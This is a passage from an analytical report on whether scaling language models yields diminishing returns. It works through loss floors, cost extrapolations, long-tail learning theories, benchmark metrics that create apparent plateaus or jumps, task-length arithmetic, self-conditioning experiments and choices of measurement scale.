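Specialists already consider the Monte Carlo figure poor. Succi and colleagues accept that language models have not hit a "wall", their term for a point where more data makes a model worse. But they call the present course unsustainable because of the energy it would consume.

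Some critics replied that the exponents look small only because the fits ignore the floor. Subtracting it gives the Chinchilla exponents of roughly 1/3, at which eight times the resources halve what remains. Succi and colleagues answer with a simple formula, in which N is the amount of the resource and p is the floor as a share of the loss at N = 1:

L(N) = p + (1 − p)·N^(−1/3)

When N is far above ((1 − p)/p)³, the floor makes up nearly all of the loss, so the total barely falls as N grows. For a floor of only 1% (p = 0.01), that threshold is about a million. Floors in real fits are much higher, which lowers the threshold, so the researchers conclude that the steeper exponent is irrelevant to large models.

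The algebra is right, but it counts the floor as error that a model should remove. If the floor is the randomness of text, neither models nor people can predict it, and the reducible loss is a fairer measure of what remains to be learned. In the original Chinchilla fit, the floor accounts for 87% of Chinchilla's loss, and a hundred times the compute halves the other 13%. Halving the loss therefore takes either a million or a hundred times the compute, depending on which loss is meant. A hundredfold increase is not much larger than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI has already made. However, the hundredfold figure depends on an estimate of the floor that the data constrain poorly.

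Succi and colleagues also give a reason to expect small exponents. In a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. The theory treats a network as approximating a smooth function with many small linear pieces. Making the pieces half as wide cuts the squared error to a sixteenth but takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is 16 times as many in four dimensions, where the exponent is 1, and about a trillion times as many in 40 dimensions, where it is 0.1. Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and expect still lower exponents for rough data, such as turbulent flow. If the theory is right, a better network of the same general kind would still have a small exponent. But the theory assumes that predicting text resembles fitting a smooth surface, which is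 a considerable simplification.

### Turning the curves into money

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) begins with a theoretical estimate of the compute needed for further progress. The error of a statistical estimate falls at best as one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. Very large networks need parameters in proportion to their data, and training compute is proportional to parameters times data. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute, so compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

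Thompson and colleagues then examined 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. On ImageNet, compute had grown as roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute instead of 16 times. A cruder estimate, based on hardware and training time, gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks. They extrapolated these trends using both a power law and an exponential.

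| ImageNet error | Training cost, power law | Training cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (the best in 2020) | $10⁶ | $10⁶ |
| 5% | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |

Thompson and colleagues presented these sums as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not as amounts they expected anyone to pay. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets if current trends continued.

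The exact figures deserve little weight. Both formulas fitted the existing results about equally well, but their cost estimates for a 5% error differ by a factor of 100 million. The choice of power also matters. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 100,000 times the compute with a power of 14, which matches the table, but only about 1,800 times with a power of 9. For translation, the starting "error" of 54.4% is apparently 100 minus a BLEU score of 45.6. The most ambitious target, an error of 10%, would then be a BLEU score of 90. The power law puts the cost of reaching it at $10³⁵, but a score that high would require nearly copying the reference translators' wording, which good human translators don't do either.

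Nobody has tested the ImageNet forecast by spending $100 billion on it. A year after the forecast, the largest vision transformer of Zhai and colleagues misclassified 9.55% of the images, nearly twice the 5% target. The broader prediction was that the cost of compute would soon hold deep learning back, but companies were willing to pay more than it assumed. The best ImageNet model of 2020 cost about $1 million to train by the same estimate, and OpenAI put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million.

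*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar calculation for programming. OpenAI had published a power law for its models' success on 23 fairly easy programming problems. Lohn redrew it to show the share of successful programs against cost in dollars. A $10 million model would succeed 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. By extrapolation, a $1 billion model would reach about 80%, and a $1 trillion model just over 91%.

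By November 2023, developers had reached 94.4% by adapting GPT-4 instead of training a larger model. According to Lohn's curve, matching that score by scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The 94.4% may also be a score on the full set of problems, on which unadapted GPT-4 scored only 67%. If so, the comparison favors scaling.

Larger models also cost more to run. Lohn estimates that spending 100 times as much on training makes a model about ten times as expensive to use. Lohn also saw signs that demand for size was weakening. The gap between successive GPT models had doubled twice, from 250 to 500 to 1,000 days, and the smallest LLaMA model had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. Download counts, however, reflect what people can run on their own hardware more than which model is worth more. Lohn accepts that fairly small improvements may prove especially valuable,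 but thinks such claims need extra scrutiny because technical returns are diminishing sharply.

### Why each addition might teach less

Even if compute were free, a model might learn less from each new batch of text. Scott Sumner makes this point in Econlib by comparing a model to someone who reads a hundred more economics books after ten good ones. He had seen the same thing happen in research on rational expectations, the theory that people use all available information to forecast the economy. The theory produced its main applications within a few years, and macroeconomics then seemed to him to make little progress. Sumner offered the comparison as an outsider and applied it only to additional data, having heard that developers had other ways to improve their models.

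Gwern suggested in reply that Sumner had misjudged the quantities, because developers who spoke of more data meant something like 1,000% more, not 10% or 50%. Such increases were possible, since early models had trained on a few million books and Google Books has closer to a few hundred million. But Sumner's reader also gets a similar increase, so this doesn't answer the comparison. A better answer is that Sumner kept the subject fixed. Economics textbooks repeat one another, while a hundred books on law, chemistry and carpentry would overlap much less with the first ten. The question is then whether a model also runs out of important subjects.

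Two theories formalize this intuition. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) considers a learner that only memorizes what it has seen. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suppose that networks acquire separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those they use most. In both theories, many all-or-nothing steps add up to a smooth power law because a few patterns are common and a great many are rare.

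Suppose, for example, that every prediction depends on one pattern, and that the k-th most common pattern is needed for 1/(k(k + 1)) of predictions. The first pattern is needed for 1/2 of them, the second for 1/6 and the third for 1/12. A model that has learned the n most common patterns gets the remaining 1/(n + 1) of predictions wrong.

| Patterns known | Predictions still wrong | Predictions that the next pattern would fix |
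|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The error follows a power law with an exponent of about 1 and no floor. Returns to data diminish faster, because rare patterns also take longer to find. The 9th pattern comes up once in 90 predictions and the 99th once in 9,900. If the model has to see a pattern once to learn it, it needs about 110 times as much text to learn 11 times as many patterns.

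Real text would need a much longer tail of rare patterns to produce the measured curves. If the number of patterns a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 means that holding ten times as many patterns reduces the loss by only 16%.

Some direct evidence suggests that the exponent comes from language itself. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* derives a formula for the data exponent from two statistics of a text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the curves of GPT-2- and LLaMA-style networks on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. The formula doesn't use pattern frequencies, so the result doesn't confirm the long-tail theories.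 But it fits Baidu's finding that better networks lowered the curves without making them steeper.

A long tail of hard problems can also produce diminishing returns from the compute a model uses while answering. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. Ten attempts will almost certainly solve a problem with p = 0.5 but almost certainly fail to solve one with p = 0.001. Yet researchers have found power laws when they average over many problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines where these laws come from in mathematics, programming and attempts to make models break their safety rules. A suitable mixture of easy, hard and nearly impossible problems is enough to produce a power law, because the easy problems are soon solved and the average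 then depends on the rest.

The later patterns may still matter as much as the earlier ones. The loss gives every token equal weight, so a pattern that comes up once in 10,000 predictions has little effect on it, whether the pattern is the spelling of an obscure surname or a dangerous interaction between two drugs. Suppose that in the example each use of pattern k is worth k times as much as a use of pattern 1. Pattern k then contributes 1/(k + 1) in total, and each tenfold increase in the number of patterns known adds about the same value. If each use is worth k² times as much, nearly every pattern contributes about the same amount, so the total value grows roughly in proportion to the number known.

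Sumner's reader may not know twice as much economics after a hundred more books, but people hire specialists for knowledge that isn't in the introductory textbooks. However, much of the tail could be trivia. The theories explain why the loss falls slowly, but not how much the remaining knowledge is worth.

They also treat the frequencies as fixed, although laboratories choose their training text. Gwern notes that a developer with more raw text can filter it more strictly for quality and uniqueness. Adding mathematical text makes mathematical patterns more common in the training data and other patterns rarer.

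### Cheaper compute and better algorithms

A small exponent is less of an obstacle if each unit of compute becomes cheaper or does more. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 each year. At that pace, the millionfold increase that halves the loss takes about five and a half years. Additional compute contributes a factor of 2,300 and algorithms a factor of 460. The loss falls by 12% a year, as long as it is well above any floor.

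Ord replies that better algorithms reduce only the constant in front of the law. If quality required exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic progress, it still does afterwards. This is a fair description, but the exponential requirement would limit progress only when algorithmic improvements slow down or the money runs out. The money could run out fairly soon, because 2,300 times the compute of a $100 million training run would cost $230 billion at constant prices. Thompson and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress was also lower, at a factor of ten every three years, and they doubted that all of it applied to the best models.

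Models have also quickly become more efficient to run. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker treats gains in efficiency as evidence against scaling. Her paper *On the slow death of scaling*, as summarized in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, lists small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These pairs show that size alone is a poor guide to quality. They don't measure the return to scale, because the models also differ in data and training methods, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. A better test would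 compare small and large models built with the same methods.

### Why poor scaling can still impress

Ord argues that AI progress is impressive per year but poor per unit of resources. He does not conclude that the laboratories made a mistake. In his account, people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed by the scaling laws because spending could still grow so much. A large company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could replace more than half of human labor might be worth the price.

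Financial returns might also rise much faster than technical scores. If they rose faster than the resources spent, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model could pay for the next until power, chips or data ran short. Models might also become good enough to find better algorithms themselves. Ord presents these as possibilities and measures none of them, but they allow someone to accept all of his arithmetic and still expect large practical gains.

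A high cost also doesn't imply a ceiling. Under a power law without a floor, anyone who can pay for the next tenfold increase gets a lower loss. An argument for a ceiling needs another premise, such as Majumdar's (2026) claim in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a maximum reliability, set by how far the available context determines the right output. For example, a model asked to write a birthday message to a stranger cannot know what the sender would have said. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context could remove and a part that comes from the ambiguity of the task, and a larger model would remove neither. Even if there is a ceiling, that doesn't show that today's models are near it.

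### The AI100 report of November 2026

AI100, a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment of AI every five years, takes this view in its 2026 report. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and toward compute used while answering. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel, which included Hooker, thinks new high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

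These limits on what developers can put in don't show that returns have fallen below the known curves. A laboratory that can't find ten times as much good text can't take the next step, however well the resulting model would have performed. The small exponents make the shortage worse because each step requires much more than the last. Longer reasoning does not obviously avoid the problem either, since o1's accuracy also rose only with the logarithm of the compute it used while answering.

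The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel based this on finding no economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is closer to a claim about practical gains, but it concerns the total return so far, not whether each addition brings less. The panel does not forecast a standstill. The last conclusion in Smith's list is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five if the current pace continues.

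## The case that the metric produces the levelling-off

A test score can level off even when the model keeps improving at a steady rate. Some defenders of scaling think many apparent plateaus arise this way. They add that small gains near the maximum score can matter a great deal because they let a model complete much longer tasks.

### How steady improvement turns into a plateau

Suppose that each new version of a model has one more unit of ability than the last, and that its chance of answering a question correctly is a logistic function of its ability:

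chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability))

| Ability | Accuracy | Gain in points | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 55 |

Ability rises by the same amount with each version, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 23 points to 3. The ratio of right to wrong answers has no maximum, and it grows by the same factor each time. The accuracy curve is symmetrical, so in a series of models that began at an ability of −4, accuracy would rise slowly at first, from 2% to 5%, and then faster.

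The logistic curve comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, and each question has a second parameter for how sharply that chance rises with ability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) applies this version to the accuracy of language models. Under this model, accuracy can level off on one test while still rising quickly on a harder one. Going from ability 3 to 4 raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on a test of difficulty 0, but by 23 points on a test of difficulty 3.

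Measured accuracy often has this S shape. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple. On two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the rise in accuracy sped up at low compute and slowed down at high compute. *Universal scaling law* also fits HellaSwag scores well with a power law after converting accuracy to the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the ability term in the formula above.

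A good fit does not show that ability itself rises steadily, because a suitable transformation can straighten almost any rising curve. A better check would be to estimate ability from an easy test and use that estimate to predict results on a harder test, where scores have not levelled off.

A "steady" gain in ability can still require exponentially more compute. If each additional unit of ability requires ten times the compute, a tenfold increase multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by only 2.7. The logistic curve can explain why each tenfold increase adds fewer points of accuracy than the last, but not why each unit of ability requires ten times the compute.

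### Apparent jumps and apparent plateaus

Much of this reasoning comes from a dispute about sudden improvements. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that are absent in small models but present in large ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps.

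They began with a simple model in which the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters. The chance of producing the right token is e^(−loss). If a test requires all L tokens to be right, and errors are independent, accuracy is that chance raised to the power L. The example below uses five-token answers and a loss that halves with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
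|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

Anyone who tested only the first two models would think they could not do the task. Accuracy then climbs by 12, 23 and 24 points, while the number of wrong tokens falls gradually.

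Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. When they added enough test questions, even the small models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the account predicts.

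"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claims that abilities jump suddenly as models grow, using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. But at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps, and two accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labeled emergent by hand. One of the two gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

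In a third set of tests, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly. When the researchers counted only the photographs reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set right.

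The same reasoning applies at the top of the curve. In the table, the gain in accuracy drops from 24 points to 17 at the last step, and one more step would add only 10. But the share of wrong answers falls by nearly half each time, from 39% to 22% to 12%. Small tests hide progress here too. On a test with 200 questions, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% is one more correct answer, and a few faulty questions could hide it.

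A researcher who suspects that the metric is causing a plateau can score the same outputs with a different metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for sudden jumps in performance. If a metric with no maximum keeps improving by similar amounts, the original metric's ceiling caused the plateau. If it also flattens, the plateau has another cause.

The table does show flattening, since the reductions in both the loss and the number of wrong tokens shrink. Schaeffer and colleagues assume this power law at the start and don't try to explain it. Their argument therefore has little force against Ord or Succi and colleagues, whose main evidence is the loss itself. It works better against someone who cites a benchmark score stuck at 95%.

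They also did not claim that all jumps are illusory. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the later literature, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. For instance, models trained from different random starting points sometimes fall into two groups, one with high scores and one with low. Some plateaus may likewise be real rather than effects of the metric.

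### From accuracy on a step to the length of a task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept that gains on short tasks are shrinking, and argue that these gains can still bring large improvements on long ones. Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

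H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising the accuracy per step, p, from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a chart of accuracy, but it lengthens the run a model can complete with 50% success from about 69 steps to 693. When p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so the length of this run is about 0.693 ÷ (1 − p), and halving the error rate doubles it. At 90% success, the run is only about 15% as long, but it still doubles each time the error rate halves.

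The formula can also be used to find the step accuracy a model needs for a task of a given length. To have a 50% chance of completing 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps, a model needs a step accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% or 98%, respectively. On a chart, these accuracies would level off even though the task length doubles each time. Sinha and colleagues connect this to a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR measures length by the time a person would need, so applying the formula to its finding requires assuming that the number of steps in a task is proportional to that time.

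The AI researcher Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic, with similar assumptions, to reach a pessimistic conclusion in a 2023 talk. On a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that any constant error rate eventually ruins a long enough output. The pessimistic and optimistic conclusions both follow, because a fixed error rate limits the length of a task and reducing the error rate raises that limit.

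### What happened when models ran long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long task when it already has the plan and all the facts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each word in a set of common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They used four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

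All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then stayed accurate for considerably more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. The researchers judged that the gains from size did not seem to be diminishing, but they did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in each model family. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

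The assumption of constant accuracy was therefore wrong. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an entirely correct history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs alone reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this. But when the history contained more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in these very large models.

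The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They suggest it comes from pretraining, because after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation of the text.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their input also leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of past mistakes. For models without reasoning, removing older turns from the input helped, but asking them to check their answers gave mixed results.

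Self-conditioning does limited damage to the formula, because the formula counts a run as a failure after one error and any further errors make no difference to H. Only the decline in accuracy before the first error shortens H. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a mistake can be repaired, because a model that has made one error is then less likely to recover.

In a separate test, the researchers gave models many words at once and found the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add up no more than six words. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated from the formula.

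| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's run is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. This comparison supports the claim that a short test can hide large differences, but it doesn't measure the return to scale, because the models differ in training and design as well as compute.

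### Dependent errors and recovery in realistic tasks

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most work, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning.

Later studies also find that errors spread. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures came from problems specific to long tasks, such as using the wrong version of an earlier result. The largest group were cascade errors, where the agent does the current step correctly but starts from a wrong intermediate result. Cascade errors differ from self-conditioning because the answer would be wrong even if the agent did the next step perfectly.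 *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studies Qwen3 models that write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work within each step, so a model's accuracy on isolated steps may be a poor guide to how well it keeps track of a task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews further evidence that the risk of failure rises after an error. Across 2,518 runs in one dataset, agents rarely caught their own mistakes and often failed to recover from the first. Most of this evidence is observational, so difficult tasks may have caused both the first error and the later ones. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent's chance of getting through a long run without failing depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers.

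The formula can be extended to include recovery from errors, and the effect could be large. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The run lengthens from 69 steps to about 693 with no improvement in step accuracy. Task length can therefore grow faster than the formula predicts if models get better at correcting themselves, and more slowly if errors accumulate before anyone notices them.

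### What longer tasks cost in compute

The formula relates length to accuracy, but the dispute about diminishing returns is about resources. The next step is a derivation from Sinha and colleagues' formula, not one of their results. Suppose that the error per step falls as a power law in compute, with no floor:

1 − p = k·C^(−a)

Since H is about 0.693 ÷ (1 − p) when errors are rare, it follows that

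H ≈ (0.693 / k)·C^a

As compute increases, task length grows with the same exponent, a, with which the error falls. In the example below, each tenfold increase in compute halves the error, so a is 0.30.

| Compute | Error per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps gained per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | – |
| 10 | 0.5% | 138 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 277 | 1.5 |
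| 1,000 | 0.125% | 554 | 0.31 |

Every tenfold increase in compute doubles the length, so successive increases add 69, 139 and 277 steps. But each extra unit of compute adds fewer steps than the one before, because a is below 1. If a were 1, length would grow in proportion to compute, and if a were above 1, each unit would add more than the last. With an exponent of 0.05, like the one Kaplan and colleagues measured for the loss, doubling the length would take about a million times as much compute.

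If compute multiplies by a constant factor every year, C^a does too, so task length grows exponentially over time for any positive a. At the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord cites, task length would double about every 11 months with a at 0.30. Doubling every seven months would require an exponent of about 0.48, if nothing else contributed. An exponential trend in task length is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to compute, but it would end if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving.

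Krajewski and colleagues' measurements allow a version of the derivation without the approximation. They found that accuracy Q on 12 benchmarks follows

−log(Q) = A / C^α

when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. On multiple-choice tests, they first adjust the scores for guessing. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. If Q is treated as the accuracy of one step, dividing ln(2) by −log(Q) gives a length of exactly (0.693 / A)·C^α. A benchmark question is not the same as a step in a longer task, however, so this shows what would follow from such a law and not how long a task any of these models could complete.

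The formula also assumes that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute. If some errors remained at any model size, they would limit how long a task the model could complete. For example, a permanent error rate of 0.1% per step would limit runs to 693 steps at 50% success, unless the model could repair its mistakes. An error floor too small to see on an accuracy chart could therefore stop task length from growing.

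Sinha and colleagues call for scaling laws fitted directly to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Without them, the exponent for step errors is uncertain. The exponent for loss on general text may be a poor substitute, because the errors that ruin a task make up only a small part of that loss.

### Another metric, another curve

The loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct token, but many applications simply use the token with the highest probability. A correct token with a probability of 0.28 might be the model's first choice or its third. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured rank. For a chosen number k, they computed RBPₖ, the share of positions in a text at which the correct token is among the model's k most probable tokens. Across 24 models from four families, they found that

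−log(RBPₖ) ∝ S^(−α)

where S is the number of parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The law holds for k from 1 to about 100 and breaks down as k approaches the size of the vocabulary, where nearly every token counts as a success. The exponents below are for the Pythia models on Wikipedia text, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Measure | Scaling exponent | Reduction from ten times the parameters | Parameters needed to halve it |
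|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.087 | 18% | 2,900 times |
| −log(RBP), k = 1 | 0.079 | 17% | 6,500 times |
| −log(RBP), k = 10 | 0.134 | 27% | 180 times |
| −log(RBP), k = 100 | 0.196 | 36% | 34 times |

So the same models improve slowly or fairly quickly on the same text, depending on what counts as a success. On other texts and model families, the exponents range from about 0.05 to 0.13 for k = 1 and from 0.07 to 0.26 for k = 100. In Baidu's image networks, too, top-5 error fell faster than top-1 error.

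But replacing probability with rank makes little difference by itself. When only the model's first choice counts (k = 1), the exponent is close to that of the loss, so the slow improvement is not specific to cross-entropy. The curve becomes much steeper only when k is larger, and a correct token ranked 80th is of little use to someone who needs the model's first choice to be right.

These results also give a rough exponent for the simplest long task, predicting a run of consecutive tokens without a mistake. Yue and colleagues note that if errors are independent, the chance of N successes in a row is RBPₖ raised to the power N. The length of run that a model completes 50% of the time then grows as S^α. For the Pythia models, ten times the parameters lengthen the run by 20% if the model's first choice must be correct every time, and by 57% if the correct token need only be among its top 100.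 Exact prediction is an unreasonably strict test of usefulness, since many continuations of a text are equally good. A task that accepts any of them could have a much steeper curve.

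## The case that the answer depends on units and axes

How quickly the Pythia models improved depended on which predictions counted as successes, so a single answer requires choosing a measure first. According to a third view, the whole dispute about diminishing returns has this problem. We can usually tell which of two models is better, but we need a unit of improvement to say that the latest gain was smaller than the one before, and researchers have not agreed on one for capability in general.

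### Ordinal and interval scales

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, where only the order of the numbers matters. The winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who finishes a minute ahead of the next runner. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because equal differences in degrees are equal differences in temperature. A ratio scale, such as time in seconds, also has a true zero, so 20 seconds is twice as long as 10, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

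An interval scale remains valid after a change of zero or unit, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale remains valid after any transformation that preserves order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying this kind of analysis to AI. In the theory it draws on, measuring means matching a relation among systems, such as "at least as capable as", to a relation among numbers. The properties of the relation among systems determine which scale the numbers form. If we know only the order of some models, the numbers we give them are ordinal.

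Calling returns "diminishing" compares the sizes of differences, so it has no meaning on an ordinal scale, which only ranks values. We could make any rising curve straight, or bend it either way, by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. The table below shows this for the five invented models from the start of the report, whose reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives their odds of success (right answers per wrong answer) on the five-token questions used earlier, taking the reducible loss as the loss per token.

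| Compute | Loss | Perplexity | Reducible loss, log to base 2 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 36.6 | 0.68 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 16.4 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 11.0 | −1.32 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 9.0 | −2.32 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 8.2 | −3.32 | 1.54 |

The gains from successive tenfold increases shrink when measured in loss and shrink faster in perplexity. They are all exactly 1 in the logarithm of reducible loss. They grow in the odds of success, from 0.02 to 0.14, 0.43 and 0.96, but shrink again in the logarithm of the odds, which is the ability scale of item response theory. If we scored each model by its training compute, returns would be constant by construction.

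Researchers routinely choose which scale to use when they analyze results. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design machine-learning algorithms, converts perplexity to its negative logarithm before measuring progress, but leaves loss and success rates as they are. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a tool that predicts missing benchmark scores. For this tool, the researchers considered raw scores, logarithms, square roots, log-odds and ranks. A transformation can work very well for prediction even if equal steps on the transformed scale don't represent equal amounts of capability.

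Some claims about scaling hold whatever vertical scale is used. If a model's loss is higher than the fitted law predicted, its perplexity is also higher than predicted, so rescaling can change how large a shortfall looks but cannot remove it. Rescaling also doesn't change how much compute it takes to match a particular model. But whether absolute or proportional gains shrink does depend on the vertical scale.

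### What logarithmic axes do

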